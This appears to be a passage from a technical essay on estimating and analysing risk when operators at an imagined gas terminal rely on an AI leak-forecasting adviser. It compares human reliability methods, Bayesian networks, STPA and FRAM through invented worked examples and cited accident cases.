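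The draft handbook tells analysts to use real data on dependence wherever they exist, and to estimate the conditional probability directly when they trust that estimate more than the formulas. It gives an example from the Reactor Safety Study. A technician sets up his test equipment wrongly 1% of the time and then uses it to calibrate three instruments. He adjusts the first without suspecting anything. When the second also appears to need adjusting, he realises his mistake nine times out of ten. If he doesn't, he will get the third wrong too:

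0.01 × 1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.001

None of THERP's intermediate levels would reproduce this sequence, because the sequence depends on how the technician interprets a second odd reading. An operator's response to a silent AI similarly depends on how he interprets the silence. A measured m, even from a modest simulator trial, would be a better guide than a level from the table.

### The origin of the 5%, 14% and 50%

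The levels were chosen by judgement rather than measured. The draft rejects a logarithmic scale because it made joint errors look too rare. It also rejects dividing the range into quarters, which would give even low dependence a conditional probability of about 0.25, because the step from zero to low dependence seemed far too large. It adopts roughly 5%, 15% and 50% because these gave believable answers for nuclear plants, and calls them interim values.

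Yang and Park report that analysts still use the formulas unchanged more than forty years later. Yang and Park tried to estimate d by having students raise a simulated reactor from 2% to 50% power. They used students because professional operators rarely made mistakes on such a simplified simulator. For eight pairs of actions, d ranged from 20% to 100%, always higher than THERP's low and moderate levels.

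These figures probably overstate dependence. Each relies on only one or two students who failed both actions, out of 12 to 16 who attempted them. Yang and Park also couldn't get a value of k free from dependence from their data, so they used SPAR-H's standard 0.001. But the students failed the earlier action in each pair between 6% and 33% of the time, which suggests that their true k was much higher. In one pair, a fifth of the students who failed the first action also failed the second. That implies a d of 20% if k is 0.001, but 11% if k is 0.10. The choice of pairs matters too, since all eight had at least one double failure.

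In an analysis they call preliminary, Yang and Park found that dependence was weaker when the two actions used different parts of the display, which supports the handbook's advice about closeness. Dependence was stronger when the actions involved different kinds of thinking, possibly because a diagnosis and the action that follows it are one task. An AI that diagnoses and an operator who acts might form a similar pair, but in this study the same student did both.

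### The AI as a performance shaping factor

Another way to fit an AI adviser into HRA is to treat it as part of the operator's working conditions. Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), who work for the energy company Equinor, propose this for offshore oil and gas in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*. Their framework treats an AI that shuts down equipment by itself as a technical safeguard, and one that helps operators interpret a flood of alarms as a performance shaping factor for the operators' task.

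Treating the AI as a performance shaping factor lets a company use the risk assessment it already has. But human reliability analysis normally gives each factor one multiplier, and the AI's effect on the operator depends on whether its advice is right or wrong. The operator whose errors depend on the AI's fails to stop 10% of releases without the AI and 4.9% with it, so the AI's average multiplier is 0.49. An analyst who applied that multiplier to the branch where the AI is silent would estimate that the operator misses 4.9% of releases, when he actually misses 60%. The analysis therefore needs one multiplier for when the AI works and another for when it fails.

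The NRC's newer method for dependence, IDHEAS-DEP, comes closer to this. The analyst first asks how two human failures are related and whether they are independent, completely dependent or somewhere in between. For cases in between, the analyst makes a quick screening estimate or does a fuller analysis. The fuller analysis treats the first failure as a change in the conditions for the next action, and the analyst adjusts the performance factors to match.

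An analyst could list how the AI's silence would change the operator's conditions at the terminal. No alarm draws his attention, he may notice the release later and have less time to respond, and he has a reason to believe that all is well. Such a list is more informative than choosing "moderate" from a table, because another analyst can dispute each item. But the method was designed for cases where one human failure follows another, and an analyst would still need to know how much a misleading silence raises the error probability.

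Ringstad and his co-authors list other conditions that could weaken the safeguards, including unclear responsibilities, loss of skill and a lack of resources to maintain the AI, but they assign no probabilities to them. Much other recent work uses AI to help with HRA itself. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), for example, discusses systems that monitor operators for stress and fatigue. It also reports that HRA still has little data and relies on expert judgement.

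### From a training rating to an error probability

HRA usually begins with the operator's task. Other methods start with the company's managers and calculate how their decisions affect the operator. In the 1990s, Paté-Cornell and Murphy developed SAM, which stands for System, Action, Management. Managers' decisions change how likely people are to act in a certain way, and those actions change how likely the system is to fail:

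P(failure given M) = Σ P(failure given action) × P(action given M)

M is a management decision, and the sum covers every action people might take.

Suppose the terminal's managers must decide whether one or two people work at night. In this example, whose numbers are all invented, somebody is checking the gauges properly during 95% of releases when two people work and 70% when one does. When the AI is silent, the crew miss 5% of releases if somebody is checking properly and 60% if nobody is.

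Two people: 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.078

One person: 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.215

Cutting the night shift nearly triples the miss rate. This accounts for the staffing decision without adding a term to the risk equation, and each number represents something that somebody could check by watching the control room.

BORA (barrier and operational risk analysis) is a Norwegian method for analysing offshore oil and gas leaks. The analyst starts with an industry-average probability for an event, lists the conditions that influence it, and gives each condition a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Assessors then rate the site on each condition from A, the best standard in the industry, to F, the worst. A rating of C is average and leaves the probability unchanged.

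Suppose that when the AI is silent, operators across the industry have an average probability of 0.10 of missing a release. Experts judge that this probability would be 0.05 at the best sites and 0.40 at the worst, so a rating of A has a multiplier of 0.5 and a rating of F has a multiplier of 4. C, the industry average, has a multiplier of 1. The other ratings are evenly spaced on either side of it, which makes B 0.75, D 2 and E 3.

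| Condition | Weight | Rating | Multiplier | Weight × multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.5 | E | 3 | 1.5 |
| Staffing | 0.3 | D | 2 | 0.6 |
| Procedures | 0.2 | B | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Total | 1 | | | 2.25 |

The revised miss rate is 0.10 × 2.25 = 0.225, and the accident frequency rises from 0.0001 to 0.000225 a year.

This resembles the socio-technical multiplier but avoids several of its problems. Here, a multiplier of 1 has a definite meaning, the industry average. The experts set the range separately for each event, so nothing limits the increase to a factor of two. The multiplier applies only to the operator's miss rate, so it would leave the risk of a lightning fire unchanged.

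BORA's main weakness is its weighted sum. Moving training from C to E adds 1.0 to the total regardless of the staffing rating. In practice, poor training probably does more harm when an operator works alone than when an experienced colleague is beside him. BORA also needs an industry average to start from, and there may not be one for operators whose AI has just missed a release.

### A common cause in a Bayesian network

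Bad management can weaken several safeguards at once. An analyst can represent this with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of causes and effects in which each item has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. Because the table can hold any probabilities, the analyst can also give poor training a larger effect when staffing is poor, which BORA's weighted sum does not allow.

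In an invented example, the terminal has an 80% chance of being well managed and a 20% chance of being badly managed.

| Management | Probability | Operator misses release when AI is silent | Shutdown fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.00025 |
| Bad | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.009 |
| Average | | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The average failure probabilities are still 0.10 and 0.01. If the failures were independent, the probability of both happening would be 0.001. The network gives 0.002, so the accident frequency doubles to 0.0002 a year, although the operator and the shutdown never affect each other.

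Analysts can also update the network after an event. If the shutdown fails a routine test, the probability of bad management rises from 20% to 60%, because bad management accounts for 0.006 of the 0.01 chance of failure. The operator's expected miss rate then doubles to 0.20. The failed valve test is therefore a reason to look at training, a connection that someone reading separate maintenance reports could easily overlook.

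Risk_OMT, a successor to BORA, uses Bayesian networks in this way. It separates the conditions people work under, such as their competence and the time they have, from the management behind those conditions. Analysts must then estimate more probabilities. An item with four causes, each rated on six levels, has 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 combinations, so analysts usually fill in the probabilities with a formula, which reintroduces assumptions about how the causes combine.

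### Listing the tasks of people and machines together

Before assigning probabilities, an analyst has to know where a person and a machine rely on each other. Ramos, Thieme, Utne and Mosleh developed *concurrent task analysis* to find these points and applied it to autonomous ships that operators supervise from shore. When such a ship meets another vessel, its software has to detect the vessel, decide on a manoeuvre and carry it out. The operators may have to monitor the software and take over. The analyst lists both sets of tasks in parallel and marks every point where one side depends on the other.

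At the gas terminal, the AI has to detect a release, predict its spread and display a warning. The operator has to notice the warning, believe it and close the valve. He also has to keep checking his gauges while there is no warning. That last task is easy to leave out of a risk model because no message from the AI prompts it. The hydrogen event tree in the previous section had no branch for it.

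The task lists let analysts see that a task is missing before they calculate with a tree that omits it, which a multiplier or a dependence level cannot do. The lists do not provide probabilities, but analysts can then estimate each task's failure probability with an HRA method, if the method is accurate enough.

### How well HRA predicts what crews do

The International HRA Empirical Study tested human reliability analysis (HRA) methods at a nuclear simulator in Halden, Norway. Operating crews handled simulated accidents, and teams of analysts using different methods predicted how likely the crews were to fail at particular actions before seeing their results.

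The analysts often recognised which actions would be difficult, but their probability estimates were less reliable. For some actions, the estimates differed by more than a factor of ten, and some estimates for the hardest actions were too optimistic. In a later study in the United States, several teams used the same method and still sometimes reached different results. The choice of method therefore explains only part of the variation, and the rest comes from how analysts understand the task.

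A factor of ten would matter a great deal at the terminal, where the estimate with dependent errors (0.00098 accidents a year) is about ten times the estimate with independent misses (0.0001). Two competent analysts could disagree by that much about the operator alone. If the same analyst assessed two designs, however, some of her error might cancel out when she compared them.

The simulator studies also have limits. They involved too few crews to confirm an estimated failure probability of 0.001, even if no crew failed, though several failures would show that the estimate was far too low. The crews also worked in conventional control rooms without AI advisers.

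In *A Model-Based Human Reliability Analysis Methodology (Phoenix Method)*, Ekanem (2013) blames the variation partly on methods that lack an explicit model of why people make errors. She also criticises these methods because they cannot model how human failures and the factors behind them depend on one another. Her criticism, made from within the HRA field, is close to what Flehmig and colleagues say about the risk equation.

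The data are also a problem. Bell and Swain acknowledged in 1983 that most of the handbook's values were extrapolated from similar tasks outside nuclear plants, and that its uncertainty ranges relied on judgement. Most of the values concerned people following rules, and little information was available on errors of interpretation or decision-making. Operators could make such errors when deciding whether to trust that all is well because an AI gives no warning.

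Collecting the missing data is feasible for a single system. If the true m is about 0.6, engineers would need roughly 90 simulated AI misses to estimate it to within 0.1 either way, at the usual 95% confidence level. Twelve operators could each face about eight misses, hidden among many correct warnings, although testing each operator repeatedly would make the estimate somewhat less precise. The result would apply to that AI, that control room and those operators.

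### When the model changes after the assessment

Conventional software keeps the performance it had when engineers approved it. Ringstad and colleagues point out that some AI models continue to learn, and that even a fixed model can get worse as conditions move away from its training data. They therefore want companies to assess AI throughout its working life. Paté-Cornell gives similar advice for risk analysis in general, because accident frequency and the analyst's knowledge both change over time.

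For an AI-assisted system, an update can change all three numbers in the joint error formula. Suppose a new model reduces the AI's miss rate at the terminal from 0.05 to 0.03. An analyst who changes only that figure, and keeps m at 0.6 and i at 0.02, would calculate

0.03 × 0.6 + 0.97 × 0.02 = 0.037

compared with 0.049 before. But m may rise as the AI improves. If it reaches 0.9, the result is 0.046, and most of the expected improvement has gone.

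To find out, the company would have to repeat the trial with 90 simulated misses after each significant update. A terminal that receives a new model every few months is unlikely to do this, and its analysts would probably keep using an m measured with an AI no longer in service.

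## Analysing unsafe control without estimating probabilities

Engineers who have no up-to-date value for m can still ask what would lead the operator to leave the valve open during a release, and change the design accordingly. *System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) is a method for doing this. The analyst looks for unsafe control actions in the whole system, including its management, without assigning them probabilities.

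Nancy Leveson of MIT devised STPA because she thought methods based on component failures no longer suited systems that rely heavily on software. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains the method and the theory behind it.

### Accidents without a broken part

One example is the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines when sensors on the legs detected touchdown. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software's requirements did not mention it. The software treated a false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

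People can also be part of such an accident. In 2012 a Tupolev aircraft touched down softly in a crosswind in Moscow, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, did not deploy. The pilots expected the reversers to work as usual and increased engine power to stop faster, but the aircraft accelerated and hit an embankment.

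Leveson concludes that safety is a problem of control. A controller, which can be a person, a computer or a company, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. It chooses its actions using a *process model*, its picture of the process's state. An accident can happen when that picture is wrong, even if every part meets its specification.

She objects that calculating risk from failure probabilities means dividing a system into parts, which works only if the parts behave the same alone as they do together. The experiments with AI advice contradict that assumption. She also argues that a failure must be random to have a probability, and that software and people do not fail at random. This second objection goes too far. Kaplan and Garrick's probabilities can express confidence, which does not require randomness, and researchers can count how often people overlook what an AI has missed.

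If the lander's engineers had thought of the false signal, they could have put it into an event tree with a probability close to 1. The example is therefore a better argument for searching more thoroughly than for giving up probabilities.

### Reliable AI and safe AI

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) applies Leveson's theory to AI and argues that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A very accurate facial recognition system can do grave harm if its owners use it to persecute people. AI weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but pilots can cope because they receive new measurements and train for sudden changes. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common measure of a classifier's accuracy, uses past disasters to make a similar argument.

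*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) lists four things that a controller needs: a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the process, and a model of it. A human controller also needs a model of how the AI behaves. The gas-terminal operator can act by closing a valve and observe by reading gauges. When the AI misses a release, the problem is his model, because he believes there is no release even though he could see it and stop it.

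*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares a well-known list of technical AI safety problems with real cases, including the Uber crash. In another case, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing a Florida highway in 2016, killing the Tesla's driver. The designers had not built the car to recognise crossing traffic of this kind, so it did not brake or give a warning. Investigators also found that its checks on the steering wheel did not keep the driver engaged. Dobbe draws two possible constraints from the crash. The car must detect crossing lorries, or its maker must restrict Autopilot to places where missing one cannot cause harm.

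Their third case is IBM's Watson. A Texas cancer centre spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law kept the developers from using patient records, so Watson learned from guidelines and published studies. It could not adapt when evidence from very few patients about a new drug changed the treatment of lung cancer. The centre closed the project before any doctor felt confident enough to use the tool on patients.

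Raji and Dobbe conclude that in official accounts, failures are rarely attributed to a technical malfunction and more often to poor interactions between the system and the people around it. Their cases illustrate this but are too few to show how common it is. Watson is an odd example of a safety failure, because the doctors' caution worked. In Florida, a better detector could have prevented the crash even with the same inattentive driver, so component performance still matters.

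### The gas terminal in four steps

A recent design for refuelling ships with compressed hydrogen is similar enough to the imaginary terminal to supply realistic details. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes an AI that estimates the size of a leak from ten seconds of sensor readings and then forecasts how the gas will spread. It can recommend slower refuelling or more ventilation, but only the operator can order them. The automatic shutdown does not depend on the AI, as in their liquid-hydrogen case. They describe STPA as a complement to traditional hazard analysis. The analysis below is an illustration for a terminal with this kind of AI.

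In the first step, the analyst lists the losses to prevent. At the terminal these could be death or injury (L-1), damage to the plant (L-2) and interrupted deliveries (L-3). The analyst then defines the *hazards*, states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions:

- H-1: Flammable gas builds up at the terminal (L-1, L-2).
- H-2: The terminal stops deliveries when there is no danger (L-3).

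Leveson and Thomas count "the operator is distracted" as a cause rather than a hazard, and warn that naming causes this early makes analysts overlook others. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint, such as "flammable gas must not build up".

The second step is to draw the *control structure*, which shows who or what controls each process and what feedback they get.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
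|---|---|---|
| Managers | Set staffing, training and procedures | Incident reports, results of drills |
| Operator | Closes or reopens the valve | Gauges, AI forecasts and warnings |
| AI | None, only advises the operator | Gas sensors |
| Automatic shutdown | Stops the transfer at the flammable limit | Gas sensors |

The table shows two weaknesses. Managers get no feedback about whether the operator still checks his gauges. The AI and the shutdown also depend on the same sensors, as they do in the hydrogen design, where the AI receives copies of the shutdown's readings. An AI fault cannot disable that shutdown, but a sensor fault could give both wrong readings. The designers include a check for missing or frozen signals, and having several sensors makes a single fault less dangerous. But sensors that all slowly drifted towards low readings could still pass the check.

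In the third step, the analyst goes through four ways in which each control action could be unsafe. For the operator's valve they are:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Leaves the valve open while gas escapes | H-1 |
| Provided | Closes the valve when there is no leak | H-2 |
| Wrong time or order | Closes it after the gas has become flammable | H-1 |
| Wrong duration | Closes it but reopens it before anyone repairs the leak | H-1 |

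*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) places a person's failure to overrule a wrong AI recommendation in the first row, and gives automation bias as a possible reason. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes errors of timing and duration as especially hard to overcome when an AI acts much faster than the people controlling it. This is less of a concern at the terminal, where the AI only advises.

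### Why the operator leaves the valve open

The fourth step is to write *loss scenarios*, which explain how an unsafe action could happen. The hydrogen AI fixes its estimate of the leak after ten seconds, because its designers expect leaks to stay roughly constant. In one plausible scenario, a damaged seal gives way further after thirty seconds, but the AI keeps forecasting the spread of the smaller leak and gives no warning. Its monitor checks for unusual inputs, so it might not react to the larger leak if the AI's training data included leaks of that size.

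Thomas (2024) traces the lander's crash from a physical event, through feedback and belief, to the wrong command. The terminal's scenario follows the same sequence.

| Link | Lander | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Physical event | Legs vibrate as they unfold | Leak grows after the AI has fixed its estimate |
| Feedback | Sensors indicate touchdown | AI gives no warning |
| Process model | Spacecraft is on the ground | Leak is too small to be dangerous |
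| Control action | Engines off in mid-air | Valve left open |
| Result | Crash | Flammable gas builds up |

The analyst then asks why the operator would believe the AI when his gauge readings are rising. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) suggests looking at the feedback people receive, their understanding of the system, and their instructions. At the terminal, the forecast might fill most of the screen, the AI might have been right for years, and the procedure might be to wait for a warning. Managers might also have reprimanded a colleague for stopping a delivery unnecessarily.

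The scenario leads to requirements for three parts of the system:

- The AI must update its estimate of the leak every ten seconds for as long as it detects gas, and warn the operator if readings rise above its forecast.
- The interface must show measured concentrations beside the forecast, with the time of the last estimate, and must display "no danger forecast" and "unable to forecast" as different messages.
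- The company must instruct operators to close the valve when any gauge passes a set level, whatever the AI forecasts, and must not punish them for stops that follow this rule. Drills must include an AI that wrongly gives no warning.

The hydrogen AI's forecast errors are a good reason to show the measurements. In tests on recorded releases, its forecasts were wrong by an average of 2.5 percentage points of concentration, and hydrogen becomes flammable at 4%. The average includes errors at much higher concentrations, so the error near 4% may be smaller.

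Engineers can check every one of these requirements without knowing m. They cannot tell from the analysis how far the requirements would reduce it.

### Functional resonance

Erik Hollnagel's *functional resonance analysis method* (FRAM) starts with ordinary work instead of unsafe actions. The analyst lists the functions that a system performs, such as detecting gas, and describes each by its input, output, preconditions, resources, timing and controls. The output of one function can be the input of another. The analyst then considers how each function varies on a normal day and how the variations could combine. *Structural causal modeling and STPA for the risk analysis* (Riccardi, Compare and colleagues, 2025) describes the principle behind FRAM, which is that variations that coincide can dampen or amplify one another, and the result can be far out of proportion to its causes.

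Suppose leaking gas becomes flammable after 120 seconds. The AI takes 20 to 40 seconds to warn of the leak, the operator takes 30 to 60 seconds to respond and the valve takes 20 to 40 seconds to close. The valve is typically closed 105 seconds after the leak starts. If all three are slow at once, it closes after 140 seconds, when the gas is already flammable, even though each is within its normal range.

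An STPA analyst could find the same problem under "wrong time or order" and would respond with a constraint, such as a limit on the total time. A FRAM analyst would also examine how people usually make up for delays, for example by responding faster when a warning comes late, so that a new rule does not stop them from doing so. Basic FRAM does not use probabilities either.

### Comparisons with failure-based methods

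Leveson and Thomas report that many evaluations have compared STPA with older methods such as fault trees and event trees. In every evaluation, they write, STPA found all the scenarios that the older methods found and many more, often involving software or no failure, and it cost much less. In some evaluations, the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found the cause.

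The blind comparisons are the most persuasive part of the account, because an analyst can lengthen a list of scenarios without making it more useful. But the account comes from the method's developers, who refer readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops. Riccardi and colleagues repeat the claim about extra scenarios but cite the handbook for it, so their paper is not independent confirmation. They also list drawbacks reported in comparison studies, including that STPA can take longer than traditional methods, especially for large systems, which conflicts with the handbook's claim about cost. Inexperience may explain part of the difference, since they also mention that teams need time to learn the method.

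Researchers have applied STPA to several systems that include AI or are otherwise new. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) examined how readily the method transfers to AI. They valued it because it covers social as well as technical parts of a system, and harms other than death and damage. The mammography analysis includes a model of what the operator knows and intends, and turns the causes it finds into testable measures such as confirmation steps. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* describes scenarios in which pressure at work undermines human checks on an algorithm. *Systemic human factors analysis of hydrogen fuel supply* uses STPA to look for unsafe human actions on ships. The UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, is testing the method on hydrogen aircraft before it decides on wider use.

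These applications suggest that analysts can use STPA well beyond the aerospace systems of Leveson's early examples. However, a list of hazards and requirements does not show whether operators make fewer mistakes after engineers act on it. Flehmig and colleagues tested their AI's forecasts on recorded releases, which also does not show what operators would do with the forecasts.

### Which scenarios matter most?

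A terminal with ten control actions has forty combinations of action and type. With five scenarios for each, its managers would face a list of 200. In *STPD*, Harel (2026), a practitioner who promotes his own extension of STPA, complains that such lists grow quickly and are hard to put in order. Leveson and Thomas argue that every result traces back to a loss, so a company can rank the losses and deal with the worst first. This ranks scenarios by severity alone, so a freak coincidence that could kill someone would rank level with an equally dangerous mistake that operators make every month.

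A guide from VTT, a Finnish research centre, describes prioritising the results as an extension to the basic method. Any ranking that includes likelihood needs supporting evidence, or it will have the same problems as a risk matrix.

A regulator also cannot tell from a list of scenarios whether a plant meets a numerical limit. One solution is to claim no credit for the parts without a reliable failure rate. Flehmig and colleagues accept that data-driven models cannot achieve the low failure rates that safety functions require, so they keep the AI outside the safety function and have the shutdown meet the standard alone. If the limit at the terminal were 0.0001 accidents a year, with two releases a year, the shutdown could fail only once in 20,000 demands. It currently fails once in 100. A company that cannot build a shutdown that reliable has to rely on the operator and the AI as well, so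 it needs a value for m.

Another objection is that the results depend on the analyst's judgement. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly so that reviewers can find gaps. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) suggests using language models to draft unsafe actions and scenarios. This could save time, but two analysts who rely on the same model might miss the same things.

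A company could estimate how many scenarios its analysts miss by having two teams analyse the same system separately. Suppose one team finds 40 scenarios, the other finds 50, and 25 appear on both lists. The second team found 25 of the first team's 40, or 62.5%. If it finds the same share of all scenarios, there are 50 ÷ 0.625 = 80 in total. The two teams together found 65, so about 15 remain. The number missed is probably higher, because scenarios that are hard for one team to think of are likely to be hard for the other.

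Harel also objects that STPA assumes engineers can identify hazards during design, although an AI's behaviour may change in use. Leveson and Thomas describe the method as iterative, so analysts can revise the list of hazards. However, someone still has to notice that the list needs revising, just as a company has to notice that its m is outdated.

Finding more scenarios does not prove that a plant will have fewer accidents. Riccardi and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the methods would not settle how to verify the benefit of their own approach in industry. Accidents are too rare to provide a quick answer, but engineers could get one from a simulator. They could build one interface from STPA's requirements and another from an event tree, then count how many AI misses operators catch with each. Joint Activity Testing, the method from the nursing study, would suit this comparison.

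### Putting STPA scenarios into a risk calculation

Some analysts use STPA to find scenarios and PRA to estimate how likely they are. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025) cites studies that combine STPA with fault trees and with Bayesian networks.

At the gas terminal, such a combination could rank the growing leak against other scenarios. With dependent errors, the AI misses 5% of releases and the operator then misses 60% of those. Suppose growing leaks make up three-fifths of the AI's misses, and that the operator overlooks 80% of them but only 30% of the rest, which keeps his average at 60%. Growing leaks then cause

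2 × 0.03 × 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.00048 accidents a year

or about half of the total of 0.00098. The requirement to keep updating the leak estimate would deserve priority. STPA supplied the scenario, but someone had to measure or guess the three-fifths and the 80%.

Riccardi and colleagues combine STPA with *structural causal models* for hydrogen trains on an Italian railway line. They take a hazard from STPA as the starting event and use the causal model to explore its consequences. Each variable in the model is a function of its direct causes and of background influences. Analysts can use the model to calculate the effect of changing a variable, which can differ from what past records suggest.

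In one of their simple examples, poor operating conditions impair both an operator and the safety device that he activates. A condition that affects both a cause and its effect is a *confounder*. At the terminal, staffing could be a confounder. The invented figures below are for releases that the AI misses.

| Staffing | Share of releases | Operator checks gauges | Missed if he checks | Missed if he doesn't |
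|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.5 | 90% | 5% | 20% |
| Poor | 0.5 | 30% | 25% | 50% |

The company's records would show that operators who checked their gauges missed 10% of these releases and those who didn't missed 46%. If everybody checked, the miss rate would be 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.15. That is much lower than the current average of 24.5%, but higher than the 10% a manager might expect from the records, because most of the recorded checks took place on well-staffed shifts.

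Several problems remain when analysts combine PRA and STPA. Many PRA analysts use "hazard" to mean the high-pressure gas itself, while in STPA the hazard is the gas's uncontrolled release. STPA scenarios can also overlap, whereas the scenarios in risk triplets must not. For example, the operator may leave the valve open both because he trusts the AI and because he is busy with another panel.

Feedback is harder to deal with because Riccardi and colleagues' causal diagrams contain no loops, so no variable can influence its own causes. In the loops that make up a control structure, variables do this routinely. For example, the operator's trust in the AI affects how often he checks his gauges, and what he finds there affects his trust. An analyst can divide time into steps, so that trust in January affects checks in January, which affect trust in February. But every link then needs its own figure,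 measured over months.
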